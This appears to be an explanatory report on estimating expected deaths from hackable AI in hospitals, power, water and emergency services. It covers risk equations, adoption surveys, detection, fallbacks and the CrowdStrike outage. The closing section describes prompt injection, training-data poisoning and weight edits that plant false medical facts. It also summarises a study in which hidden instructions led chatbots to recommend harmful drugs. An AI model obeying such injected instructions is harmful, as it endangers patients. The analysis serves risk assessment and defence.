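# Estimating Expected Deaths and Other Harms from Hackable AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure

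## What would an estimate of deaths from a hackable AI system measure?

Hospitals, power grids, water utilities and other critical services increasingly rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, monitor equipment and flag people in danger. Attackers can manipulate, corrupt or shut down some of these AI systems. An estimate of expected deaths is the average number of extra deaths per year that would result, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Insurers calculate a similar average before setting a premium. The actual count may well be zero in most years, so the estimate is not a forecast for next year.

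Hospital warning models show what such an estimate must measure. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a hospital system in New Jersey, reported on the Epic Deterioration Index, a model included with Epic's medical records software. Every 15 minutes, the software recalculates a patient's risk score from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. It alerts a rapid response team when the score reaches the highest category. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. After the system went live, the share of these patients who died fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent, and the odds of dying, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 18 percent. The researchers credit staff training and new routines along with the algorithm. Many hospitals buy from the same supplier. Epic had 42 percent of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision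 support tools show modest performance*.

Suppose an attacker finds a way to suppress the alerts of such a model in every hospital that runs it. The screens look normal, so nurses continue their rounds as usual. Some patients get help later than they would have, and a few die because of the delay. The estimate counts only those deaths. Most of the patients who die while the alerts are off would have died anyway, since even with the system working, 18.6 percent of the high-risk patients in New Jersey died.

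### AI as target, as tool and as accident

A hospital that works this way is AI-dependent infrastructure, meaning a critical service that relies on an AI system's output to work normally. A clinic that uses a chatbot to draft letters is not AI-dependent, because its patients would get the same care without it. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a planning note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Sheh and Stanley (2026) expect such reliance to grow in both office computing and operational technology. Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches.

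The warning model in the example is a cyber-exploitable model, meaning a deployed AI model that an attacker can manipulate, corrupt or disable, either directly or through the software and data around it. For example, an attacker could falsify the blood pressure readings before they reach the model, without tampering with the model itself. A vulnerability is the specific weakness that the attacker uses.

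A framework that the US Department of Homeland Security announced in November 2024 separates three kinds of danger that writers on AI and infrastructure often conflate. The law-firm site Alston Privacy summarises them as attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures of AI design and implementation. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), illustrates the difference between the first two. AI that balances the loads on a power grid is a system to secure, while a criminal's use of AI to write convincing malicious emails is something others must thwart. Terminology adds to the confusion, because *threat modelling* in cybersecurity means identifying threats to a system, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that people who work on the most advanced AI sometimes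 use it for threats from the system.

An estimate of expected deaths from hackable AI covers deaths from attacks on AI systems. Attackers' own use of AI tools affects the estimate only through uplift, which is the resulting increase in the attackers' number, speed or success.

The estimate should exclude deaths that would have happened without the attack, so its baseline has to include the system's ordinary failures. Hospital warning models miss patients even when nobody has attacked them. A meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's tools, described by TechTarget, gave the deterioration index a score of 0.79 and a separate model for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination between patients. Epic replied that most of those studies tested first-generation models. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023) reports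 that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its Epic sepsis model in April 2020 because COVID-19 patients were setting off so many false alerts. In their guidance for operators of physical infrastructure, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, also list manipulation by attackers separately from poor data, gradual loss of accuracy and unreliability.

At the bedside, an alarm lost to an attack can look the same as one that would have failed anyway. In *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026) tested whether alarms would have gone off without an attack. They took recordings from 627 intensive-care alarms, inserted falsified sensor signals by computer, and ran the same alarm rule on the clean and altered versions. On records with a genuine emergency, the rule lost 38 percent of its heart-rate alarms when they falsified one signal and 48 percent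 when they falsified two signals to be consistent with each other. The monitor was a simple rule they wrote themselves, with no AI in it, and a lost alarm does not necessarily lead to a death. The design is still useful because it compares the same patient with and without the attack, while real hospital records contain only one of the two cases.

### What can happen, how likely it is, and what follows

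Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each set of answers forms a triplet of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the complete list of triplets. The nuclear power industry and its US regulator, in particular, adopted this definition (National Research Council, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, 2014). For the warning model, one scenario might be that alerts fail in one hospital for an afternoon, and another that they fail in a hundred hospitals for a week. The scenarios must not overlap, or the estimate will count the same deaths twice.

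No such list of scenarios is complete, as critics of early reactor studies pointed out. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" for every scenario nobody had thought of. The fact that none of these has happened yet is always available as evidence, and a longer operating record supports a lower estimate of their frequency. This evidence is weak for a type of AI system with only a few years in service.

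They also held that risk depends on what the observer knows. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was safe to reach into his mailbox, because he didn't know somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. A hospital that doesn't know about the vulnerability in its warning model is in much the same position. Its estimate should rise sharply when it learns of the vulnerability, even though the model hasn't changed.

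### The equation

To get from a list of scenarios to expected deaths, multiply six quantities within each scenario and add up the results:

Expected deaths per year = sum over scenarios of (A × P × Q × N × b × r)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Attack attempts per year | Attempts to suppress the alerts |
| P | Chance that an attempt affects the model as intended | The alerts stop |
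| Q | Chance that the effect reaches people before a check or fallback stops it | Nobody notices the silence in time and returns to manual checks |
| N | Number of people exposed | High-risk patients in the affected hospitals while the alerts are off |
| b | Baseline risk of death over the period | Share of those patients who would die with the alerts working |
| r | Relative increase in that risk | How much larger the share becomes without the alerts |

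A fallback is the manual or simpler procedure that a service uses when its AI system fails. The first three factors together give the number of attacks per year that reach people. N × b is the number of deaths expected among the exposed people even without an attack, and multiplying it by r gives the number of extra deaths. An r of 0.1 means one extra death for every ten that would have happened anyway. N and b must cover the same period. Applying an annual death rate to a two-day outage would make the estimate about 180 times too high.

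Going by the New Jersey figures, if losing the alerts undid the whole improvement, the risk of death would rise from 18.6 back to 23.1 percent. That would make r about 0.24, or closer to 0.17 using the adjusted odds. The real value could easily be lower, because staff keep their training when the software fails. It could also be higher. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause operators of physical equipment to lose their manual skills. If nurses lose theirs in the same way, a ward that has relied on alerts for years may cope worse without them than one that never had them.

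An alert that tells clinicians what they already suspect contributes almost nothing to r. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites an evaluation of the Epic sepsis model by Kamran and colleagues. On the same scale as before, the model scored 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than guessing, on those made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment. Suppressing alerts that only confirm a suspicion would cause fewer deaths than one would expect from the 0.87 score.

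Two published frameworks have a similar structure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the frequency of triggering events by the probability that the whole chain of events follows and by the resulting harm. It splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, which is a sensible way to estimate A. However, it models attackers who use AI as a tool, and it measures harm in dollars. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has separate terms for the chance of a technical failure, the chance that the failure causes harm despite the controls around the system, and the severity of that harm. The first two correspond roughly to P and Q. *R-BED* is presented with the caution that it is not a validated forecasting model. The six-factor equation needs the same caution, since all of its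 uncertainty comes from the inputs rather than the multiplication.

An estimate can be wrong even when every input is right on average, because attackers choose their targets and the factors therefore tend to be correlated. Suppose two hospital groups face equally many attempts. The first has 10,000 patients and a 20 percent chance that an attempt works; the second has 1,000 patients and a 2 percent chance. Multiplying the average chance by the average number of patients gives 605 patients per attempt, but the true average is 1,010. This is why the estimate sums over scenarios, each of which should be narrow enough that its six numbers describe the same situation.

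*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same AI system can have a low or a high probability of causing harm depending on how one defines the event. Harm from any single interaction may be very unlikely, while harm from millions of them is close to certain. Because A counts attempts over a year, the equation estimates total harm for the year rather than harm from a single interaction.

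### Expected deaths and the chance of a catastrophe

Kaplan and Garrick would have objected to the equation as a definition of risk. They thought "probability times consequence" was misleading and preferred "probability and consequence", because multiplication makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent small loss. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) quotes the definition behind many international safety standards, which describes risk as a "combination" of the two without specifying whether to multiply them.

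The usual supplement to an expected value is an exceedance probability, the chance that harm in a year is at or above a stated level, such as 50 deaths. The two measures can rank the same pair of risks in opposite orders. In this invented example, a hundred hospitals either run separate warning models, which attackers must defeat one at a time, or all share one model.

| Arrangement | Chance of a harmful attack per year | Deaths per attack | Expected deaths per year | Chance of 50 or more deaths |
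|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 2% at each hospital, independently | 1 | 2 | Practically zero |
| One shared model | 1% at all hospitals together | 100 | 1 | 1% |

The separate models are twice as dangerous when measured by expected deaths. Only the shared model is dangerous when measured by the chance of at least 50 deaths, because it allows a common-mode failure, the simultaneous failure of many systems through one shared component or weakness. The separate models are worse again when the level is one death, at roughly 87 percent against 1 percent. Since the choice of level can change which design looks more dangerous, reporting a curve of exceedance probabilities over all levels is more honest than reporting the probability at just one.

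Power engineers and insurers already work with such curves. *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024) uses a utility's outage records to plot the probability that the cost to customers of one event exceeds any given amount. It then multiplies by the number of events per year to get the yearly frequency of large ones. *Modeling catastrophic deaths using EVT with a microsimulation approach to reinsurance pricing* (2013) does something similar for accidental deaths. It estimates that the toll has a 1-in-200 chance of exceeding 320 in a given year, but the upper confidence limit for that threshold is 4,200. The limit is about thirteen times the estimate even with real death records to work from, which suggests that estimates of rare, large death tolls from attacks on AI would be very uncertain.

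The six factors can also give an exceedance probability if the analyst keeps each scenario's yearly frequency (A × P × Q) separate from its death toll (N × b × r). Let λ be the sum of the frequencies of all scenarios with a toll of at least 50. If attacks arrive independently, the chance of at least one such event in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), which is close to λ when λ is small. This shortcut misses years in which several smaller attacks together kill at least 50 people, and it treats each scenario's toll as fixed.

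Which measure should count for more is partly a question of values. Expected deaths can be added across hospitals and compared with the cost of a repair, and each life counts equally whether the incident is small or large. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a critique of safety bounds for a physics experiment, defends expected fatalities as a minimum test. It argues that if the certain loss of that many lives would be unacceptable, so is the gamble, and that because people are normally averse to risk, the gamble should if anything face a stricter standard. The leader of one of the safety panels it criticised thought it "absurd" to multiply a tiny probability by the population of the world. Attacks on hospitals involve far less extreme numbers, and the case for reporting both measures seems strong there. A health ministry may budget using expected deaths, but it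 needs the tail to decide how many spare staff and beds to keep.

### Other units of harm

Deaths are comparatively easy to define and count, but a death count leaves out everyone who survives with injuries or illness. For example, it excludes a patient who survives with failed kidneys after treatment starts hours late. Counting injuries instead requires only that b and r describe the risk of injury, but a simple count gives a broken wrist the same weight as a severed spinal cord.

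Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) deal with both problems but have drawbacks of their own. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. The measure adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with illness or disability, which are weighted from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). Counting DALYs instead of deaths can change how risks rank. A hospital patient who dies a year early loses about one DALY, while a child killed by contaminated water loses decades. People disagree about whether this is a strength or a flaw, because the measure gives less credit for saving people who are old or already disabled. DALYs also leave out fear, lost wages and disrupted lives.

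TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes that engineers often convert all consequences to money and express risk in euros per year. They usually convert deaths using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. An estimate in money can be compared directly with the price of a safeguard, and it can include the cost of the outage itself. But the amount people will pay depends on their income, and a few deaths can be hard to notice in a total that includes a large commercial loss.

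An estimate can also report harms without this conversion. *R-BED* permits hours of outage or persons affected as units. For consequences with no natural scale, such as damage to reputation, it recommends giving the probability of reaching a stated level instead of inventing numbers to average. Kaplan and Garrick let damage have several dimensions and reprinted a table for rail shipments of spent nuclear fuel. Its rows are numbers of people, its columns are radiation doses, and each cell gives the probability of exceeding both. A similar table for a power grid could set deaths against hours without electricity. It would capture the harm from an attack that killed two people and blacked out a city for three days, most of which a count of deaths would miss.

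## How many people depend on these systems, and who would catch a failure?

Of the six factors in the equation, N (the number of people exposed) and Q (the chance that the effect gets past every check and fallback) depend mostly on the service under attack. Estimating either one starts with an inventory of where the AI is and what people do with its output. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from CISA and eight partners, advises operators to list their AI components and anything else that relies on them. Estimating deaths requires answering five questions about each entry on that list.

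| Question | Factor it informs | Answer for the hospital warning model |
|---|---|---|
| Which service uses the system, and how many people does it serve? | N | Wards with high-risk patients |
| Which decision depends on the output? | N and r | Whether a rapid response team comes to the bed |
| Does the system advise a person or act alone? | Q | It alerts staff, who decide on treatment |
| How long can the service run without it? | Q and r | As long as nurses can keep up manual checks |
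| How many other sites use the same product? | N | Every hospital that has switched on the same model |

The third and fourth questions measure dependence, and their answers can conflict. An AI system that adjusts pumps by itself has a lot of authority, but the plant hardly depends on it if an ordinary controller can take over within a second. The plant can depend more on a system that only gives advice, if the people it advises have forgotten how to do the job without it.

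Operators may not know about every AI system they own. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and some of those need an internet connection to work. CISA therefore recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features, say where the models run, and let operators turn the features off.

### What hospitals report

The best adoption data come from US hospitals. Every year the American Hospital Association surveys them about information technology, asking the person at each hospital who knows most about the subject to reply. The results cover predictive AI, which produces a score or forecast, such as a patient's risk of deteriorating, and generative AI, which produces new text, such as a draft of the doctor's notes.

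| Share of US hospitals using it | 2024, within the health record system | 2025, within the health record system | 2025, anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | 71% | 57% | 69% |
| Generative AI | 31.5% | 61% | 77% |

The 2024 figure for predictive AI comes from ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, and the 2024 figure for generative AI comes from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). The 2025 figures come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which also found that 81 percent of hospitals used at least one of the two kinds. Generative AI spread fast, but the jump from 31.5 to 77 percent overstates the growth because the earlier survey counted only tools within the record system. Use of those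 tools alone almost doubled, from 31.5 to 61 percent.

The reported fall in hospitals' use of predictive AI from 71 to 57 percent is unlikely to mean that one in seven removed its models within a year. Part of the gap comes from how the analysts treated hospitals that answered "don't know". ONC left them out, while Richwine and colleagues counted them as not using AI. That can't explain much of the gap, because Everson and colleagues' breakdown of the 2024 replies includes those hospitals and still adds up to 68.5 percent. The 2025 survey also asked separately about AI outside the record system, and some hospitals may have reported their predictive AI there instead. An analyst who needs one number for predictive AI would do better to use "about 70 percent, in one form or another" than to infer a trend.

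These percentages are shares of hospitals, but N is a number of people. In 2024, 96 percent of large hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 59 percent of small ones. If small, medium and large hospitals averaged 40, 200 and 600 beds, the 71 percent of hospitals that used predictive AI would have had about 84 percent of the beds. The gap in use was even wider between hospitals that belong to a larger system (86 percent) and independent ones (37 percent).

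There is also a bias in the other direction, which raises the 71 percent. Only about half of hospitals replied, and the analysts weighted the replies to correct for differences in size, ownership, location and a few other characteristics, but not in who supplied the hospital's record system. In 2024, 90 percent of hospitals using the leading supplier, Epic, had predictive AI, compared with 50 percent of other hospitals. Epic's customers make up 53 percent of the 2025 sample, although TechTarget put Epic's market share at 42 percent in 2024. If 42 percent is the true share and Epic's customers were just more likely to reply, the 71 percent would drop to about 67, which is a small correction compared with the other uncertainties in the estimate.

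Treating every hospital with AI as dependent on it for patients' safety would cause a much larger error. In 2025, 70 percent of hospitals used AI to predict how inpatients would fare, 55 percent to help interpret medical images and 41 percent to recommend treatments. But the most common use, at 73 percent, was writing up conversations between clinicians and patients, and 53 percent used AI for scheduling. A corrupted schedule could delay an operation, but it exposes far fewer people to a risk of death than a corrupted scan. The survey covers which AI tools hospitals use, what for, and who made them, but not whether staff can overrule a tool or how the ward would manage without it, so it helps estimate N but contributes almost nothing to estimating Q.

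### Power, water, transport and emergency calls

There are good descriptions of how operators of physical infrastructure use AI, but few counts of those uses. CISA lists both established and potential uses, sorted by how close they are to the equipment. At the closest level, some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a safe state. At the next level, models monitor equipment for early signs of trouble and alert operators. Across a whole site, models predict which machines need maintenance and recommend actions to staff. Staff mostly use large language models, the kind behind chatbots, in business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

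AI systems closer to the equipment generally have more authority over it. A model inside a controller can change what a pump does before anybody sees the output, while a maintenance forecast goes to a planner first. CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of industrial equipment unless a person is involved, and adds that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for it. If operators follow that advice, most industrial AI will only advise people, but the guidance has no figures on how many operators do.

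The European Union publishes rates of AI use by industry, but they are coarse. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 9 percent of firms supplying electricity, gas or water used AI in 2021. That figure is probably far too low now, because the rate for all industries rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025, according to the European Data Portal. Even a current rate would combine power companies with waterworks and count firms that use AI only for tasks such as sorting invoices.

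*The Invisible Backbone*, a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes US energy companies using AI to maintain the grid, detect unusual events and manage energy. It also describes a government transport department using AI to predict flight delays. Neither the report nor the CISA guidance gives an adoption rate for American power companies, water utilities or transport operators. An estimate for a particular railway or reservoir therefore has to start from that operator's own inventory, and a national estimate for those sectors would depend on a guess at the adoption rate.

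According to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, 42 percent of the emergency call centres in one survey did not use AI yet but were interested. Some of the others presumably had no interest, so the share using AI was probably below 58 percent. Among the adopters, one in four used AI to transcribe calls as they happened, 19 percent used it to translate, and 10 percent were trying out automated triage or virtual assistants. Triage determines who gets help first, so a manipulated triage system could kill people fairly directly. A bad transcript matters less while the dispatcher is still listening to the caller, but a dispatcher who doesn't speak the caller's language may have no way to check a bad translation.

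The failure of an AI system can endanger people who don't use it. At an emergency communications centre in Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant handles up to 40 percent of calls on the non-emergency administrative lines, according to a CISA (2025) sheet on AI in emergency communications. If an attacker disabled the assistant, those calls would presumably go back to staff, and if the same people answer emergency calls, callers in danger could wait longer. The inventory should therefore record who would take over the AI's work and what else they do.

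### Would anyone notice?

An attack fails to reach people if somebody notices it in time and the fallback then works. Let d be the chance of noticing in time and f the chance that the fallback works once staff turn to it. Then

Q = 1 − d × f

Shutdowns and manipulation differ mainly in d. When an attacker switches a system off, the screen goes blank, so d is close to 1 and Q depends almost entirely on the fallback. If the attacker instead alters the output but the screen looks normal, d can be very low, and then even an excellent fallback rarely helps because people seldom know to start it.

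The chance of catching a failure in time, d, depends on how often people check the output against something else and how long they have before harm occurs. If effective checks come at random with an average of c per hour, the chance of at least one within t hours is 1 − e^(−ct). Suppose nurses compare the model's score with their own impression of the patient every four hours and recognise a false score half the time, so c is 0.125. If a missed alert takes six hours to become dangerous, d is about 0.53. With the same rate of checking but only five minutes before a pump damages a water main, d is about 0.01. If the fallback works 80 percent of the time in both cases, Q, the chance that the failure is not caught and handled in time, is 0.58 for the hospital and 0.99 for the pump. CISA likewise warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware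 of them.

The weakest assumption in that example is that nurses recognise a false score half the time. Measuring the actual rate takes an experiment in which staff work through realistic cases, some with correct AI advice and some with advice that researchers have deliberately made wrong. A comparison group needs to see the same cases without advice, so that researchers can separate the mistakes the AI caused from those people would have made anyway. Even then, the result will probably overstate how often nurses catch false scores, because participants who see bad advice in every third case become suspicious, while a nurse who has seen good advice for two years has little reason to be.

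People may catch fewer failures than one would hope. CISA warns that operators who rely too much on AI may miss critical safety information if the AI misses it, and may misinterpret its output. False alarms make this worse by distracting staff, and they reduce the value of security monitoring more than people often realize. If tampering happens at a site on one day in a thousand, and a detector catches 99 percent of it but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of normal days, only about 9 percent of the alarms will be real. Staff who find nothing in nine out of ten alarms may respond more slowly to the next one.

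Whether anyone catches a failure also depends on whether the system gives too many alerts or too few. The false alerts that led the University of Michigan Hospital to switch off its sepsis model were easy to notice. Too few alerts would have been harder to spot, since that can just mean the patients are stable. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would presumably suppress alerts rather than trigger false ones.

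Until someone measures d for the task, an estimate should use a wide range for it. If f is 0.8, raising d from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers Q from 0.84 to 0.36, so uncertainty about d alone changes expected deaths by a factor of more than two.

Institutional checks could raise d, but they mostly work too slowly. ONC found that 79 percent of hospitals with predictive AI in 2024 evaluated or monitored at least some of it after installation. According to Everson and colleagues, only 53 percent did so for most or all of their models. Such reviews might catch a model whose accuracy has declined for months, but they would probably miss an attack that lasts an afternoon. Hospitals also tend to assign them to people who look at clinical accuracy. Two-thirds named a special committee as responsible for evaluating predictive AI, and 60 percent named department heads. IT staff may be the most likely to recognise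 tampering, but only 41 percent of hospitals named them, the lowest share for any group.

Better checks compare the AI's output with something an attacker would have to falsify separately. CISA suggests training staff to validate the output with alternative sensors, such as vibration or voltage readings, or with their own senses. A second reading that travels over the same compromised network may only add false reassurance, because an attacker can falsify both signals so that they agree, as Ugwuabonyi and Perkins did in their alarm tests.

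### How long does the fallback hold?

Once people notice a failure, they need another way to do the work. CISA recommends that every process with AI be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation, and that operators decide in advance how bad the AI's output must get before they switch. Traditional automation can run indefinitely if it still works and doesn't have the same weakness. People running the process manually get tired and may be out of practice.

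A fallback is often slower than the system it replaces. Epic's software updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Suppose a nurse with 30 patients needs five minutes to work out each score by hand. One round takes 150 minutes, so matching the software would take ten nurses doing nothing else. A round every four hours would take about two-thirds of one nurse's time, which is feasible, but patients who deteriorate between rounds would wait longer for help. It is best to lower r to reflect this remaining harm and still count the fallback as working. Raising Q as well would count the same deaths twice.

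Some work cannot be done by hand when a system fails. A doctor told Fortune (2024) about a cyberattack at a private hospital that forced staff to write patient records by hand and left cardiologists unable to review electrocardiograms, the recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The inventory should therefore name a fallback for each decision, since "we revert to paper" may cover only a few of them.

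Evidence on how long staff can manage without these systems is mostly indirect, because outage reports give the length of the downtime but seldom describe how well staff coped. The reports do help show how long a fallback has to last. After a faulty software update in July 2024, the median downtime for affected US hospitals was about five hours, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*, but some outages lasted more than 48 hours. A fallback plan for one shift would have covered the typical outage but not the longest ones, where more of the harm is likely to occur. The consultancy Chartis expected recovery to be hardest for small rural health systems, which often have no formal IT department.

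Practice helps staff handle failures, and emergency call centres get it often. ISE Magazine's *Burnout, Cyber Vulnerability, and Outdated Technology Threaten Emergency Service Readiness* reports that 88 percent of them had a technology outage within a year, up from 75 percent the year before. The figures come from an annual survey by NENA, a professional association, and Carbyne, a vendor that could benefit from showing that old technology fails. Still, a centre that has an outage every year can estimate f from its own logs. A hospital whose warning model has never failed has no such logs, so it would have to turn the alerts off during a drill and observe what happens. Hospitals already run similar drills in which staff work without electronic records, as Healthcare Brew describes.

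### When many sites fail together

All of this can be estimated one site at a time, but N also depends on how many sites fail at once. The clearest recent example of a common-mode failure is the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, which involved no attacker and no AI. The security company released a faulty update to its Falcon software, a type of product hospitals had bought to prevent shutdowns, and computers running certain versions of Windows crashed around the world.

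A year later, a team led by University of California San Diego researchers published an estimate of how many US hospitals the failure had disrupted. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, the researchers studied hospitals that used Epic's records and had at least one public connection point for exchanging health data. They regularly sent signals over the internet to those points and to the hospitals' other public addresses, and recorded which stopped responding on the day of the outage. Of 2,232 hospitals, 759 (34 percent) lost at least one service. The scan of general addresses alone identified 460 of them, the scan of data-exchange points alone identified 206, and both scans identified the other 93.

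Of the 1,098 services that stopped responding, the researchers classed 239 as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring and systems for viewing X-rays and scans. If each belonged to a different hospital, about 11 percent of the hospitals lost a patient-facing service. Another 169 services supported operations such as staff scheduling, and 58 supported research. The remaining 632, more than half, were irrelevant to the hospital's ongoing work or could not be classified. The researchers did not measure harm to patients.

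CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". It objected that the researchers never verified that the systems ran Windows or CrowdStrike's software, never asked the hospitals, and ignored an unrelated outage of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, at around the same time. This is a serious objection to the claim about the cause. The researchers scanned before, during and after the outage, which helps to rule out services that are always unreachable but can't separate two failures that happen together. They also acknowledged that an address that doesn't respond strongly suggests downtime but doesn't prove it. The Azure outage is particularly relevant to this sample because, according to Chartis, an Epic cloud platform runs on Azure.

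Even if the objection is right, hundreds of hospitals had services that stopped responding on the same day. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), written that day from hospitals' reports, describes delayed and cancelled procedures, diversions, and a switch to downtime procedures, though some hospitals noticed little or nothing. CrowdStrike itself apologised and acknowledged that the incident had an impact. If Azure caused some of the 759 disruptions, those hospitals' services still failed together because they shared a supplier, and that matters more for estimating N than which supplier it was.

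The 34 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of a supplier's customers that a shared failure would hit, because nobody established how many of the 2,232 hospitals were CrowdStrike customers. If only half were, and CrowdStrike caused all the disruptions, then 68 percent of its customers in the sample were affected. If Azure caused many of the disruptions, the share could be far lower. The scan also could not reliably detect services in the cloud or behind a firewall, so it may have missed some disruptions.

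The hospital association also noted that the outage affected some hospitals indirectly, because local emergency call centres were down. The people exposed to a shared failure can therefore include those whose own hospital is working normally. A shared failure can also disable the fallback. A backup that works on 95 percent of ordinary days has an f of zero if it runs on the computers that crashed, so f should be the chance that the fallback works given that the failure has happened.

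AI adds shared components that are harder to see. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that only a handful of companies build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, so a vulnerability in one can spread to everything built on it. Richwine and colleagues found that 85 percent of hospitals with generative AI in 2025 had tools from third-party developers, but tools with different brand names may run on the same model. Concentration is easier to see in predictive AI, where 74 percent of the hospitals using it had models from the company that supplied their records system. The number of hospitals sharing a supplier is only an upper limit on how many run the same model, because hospitals switch on different models and adapt some of them.

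For the warning model, N is the number of customers the supplier has, multiplied by the share that use the model, the share of those that the attack reaches, and the number of patients exposed at each. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 hospitals as customers and 60 percent of them use the model. Each has 20 high-risk patients when the attack begins and admits five more per day, so 30 are exposed over two days. If the attack reaches every hospital that uses the model, N is 18,000. If it reaches a tenth of them, N is 1,800, and if it stays within one hospital, N is 30. These are separate scenarios, and each needs its own Q. An attack on 600 hospitals may be easier to notice than an attack on one, because staff at any of them could raise the alarm for the rest, provided someone is able to pass it on.

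## What do security tests and vulnerability scores say about the chance of a successful attack?

In the equation, P is the chance that an attempt affects the model as the attacker intends. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of laboratory attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants, but this is only one component of P. Security organisations also rate vulnerabilities, often on a scale from 0 to 10, but most of these scores are not probabilities.

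### How attackers compromise a deployed model

The model's input, such as the blood pressure readings a warning model uses, is often the easiest thing to attack. Changing a few words or pixels is sometimes enough to alter the output, so people may not spot the manipulation.

Prompt injection means manipulating a language model's input. Language models read their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, so an instruction hidden in a document can override the developer's. Attackers can also hide instructions in images or in a file's metadata, according to *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025). If a hospital's AI assistant reads referral letters from outside, an attacker may not need access to the hospital's network.

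Attackers can also interfere before the model goes into service. They can poison the training data so that the model makes a particular mistake, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears. Someone with access to the finished model can change it directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports that altering 1.1 percent of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, planted false medical facts while the model did as well as before on other medical tasks. A hospital that tested only overall accuracy before installing such a model would probably not notice the change. Reaching a supplier's data or model is harder than sending a malicious document, but one success could affect every customer.

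Finally, attackers can attack the software around the model. They might break into the database that feeds the model or the program that displays its output, or overload the server until it stops responding. In these cases, P depends little on how well the model resists manipulation.

### A test of prompt injection in medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) measured how often prompt injection makes chatbots recommend dangerous treatments. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient describes a complaint, asks for treatment and then asks whether the treatment is safe. They ran each scenario on three small commercial models, three times with an attack and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations. In each attack, a program added hidden instructions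 to the patient's request for treatment. These instructions used details of the case to promote red ginseng or an opioid in the milder scenarios, and cited fabricated research in the most dangerous ones.

| Model | Unsafe advice in the main recommendation | Unsafe advice after the question about safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
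| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All attacked conversations | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without an attack, the models gave unsafe advice in 4 of 108 main recommendations, so the attack accounts for about 91 of the 94 percentage points. The baseline matters more in the last column. In the opioid scenarios, half of the attacked conversations still contained bad advice at the end, but so did 28 percent of the unattacked ones.

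Lee and colleagues report a 91.7 percent success rate (33 of 36 conversations) for extremely harmful advice, such as prescribing thalidomide in pregnancy. But they list five scenarios at that level, which makes 45 conversations, and the refusals they describe would leave 42 successes, or 93.3 percent. They seem to have switched the counts for the two highest levels of harm, which hardly changes the result.

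In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of the time, using code in the patient's browser to alter the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five. None of them recommended it without the attack. With only five runs per model, even five successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48 percent. Claude 3 Haiku had refused to recommend thalidomide in the main experiment, and Lee and colleagues take the later result as a sign that such resistance is limited. But the later test used a different model and a different attack, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

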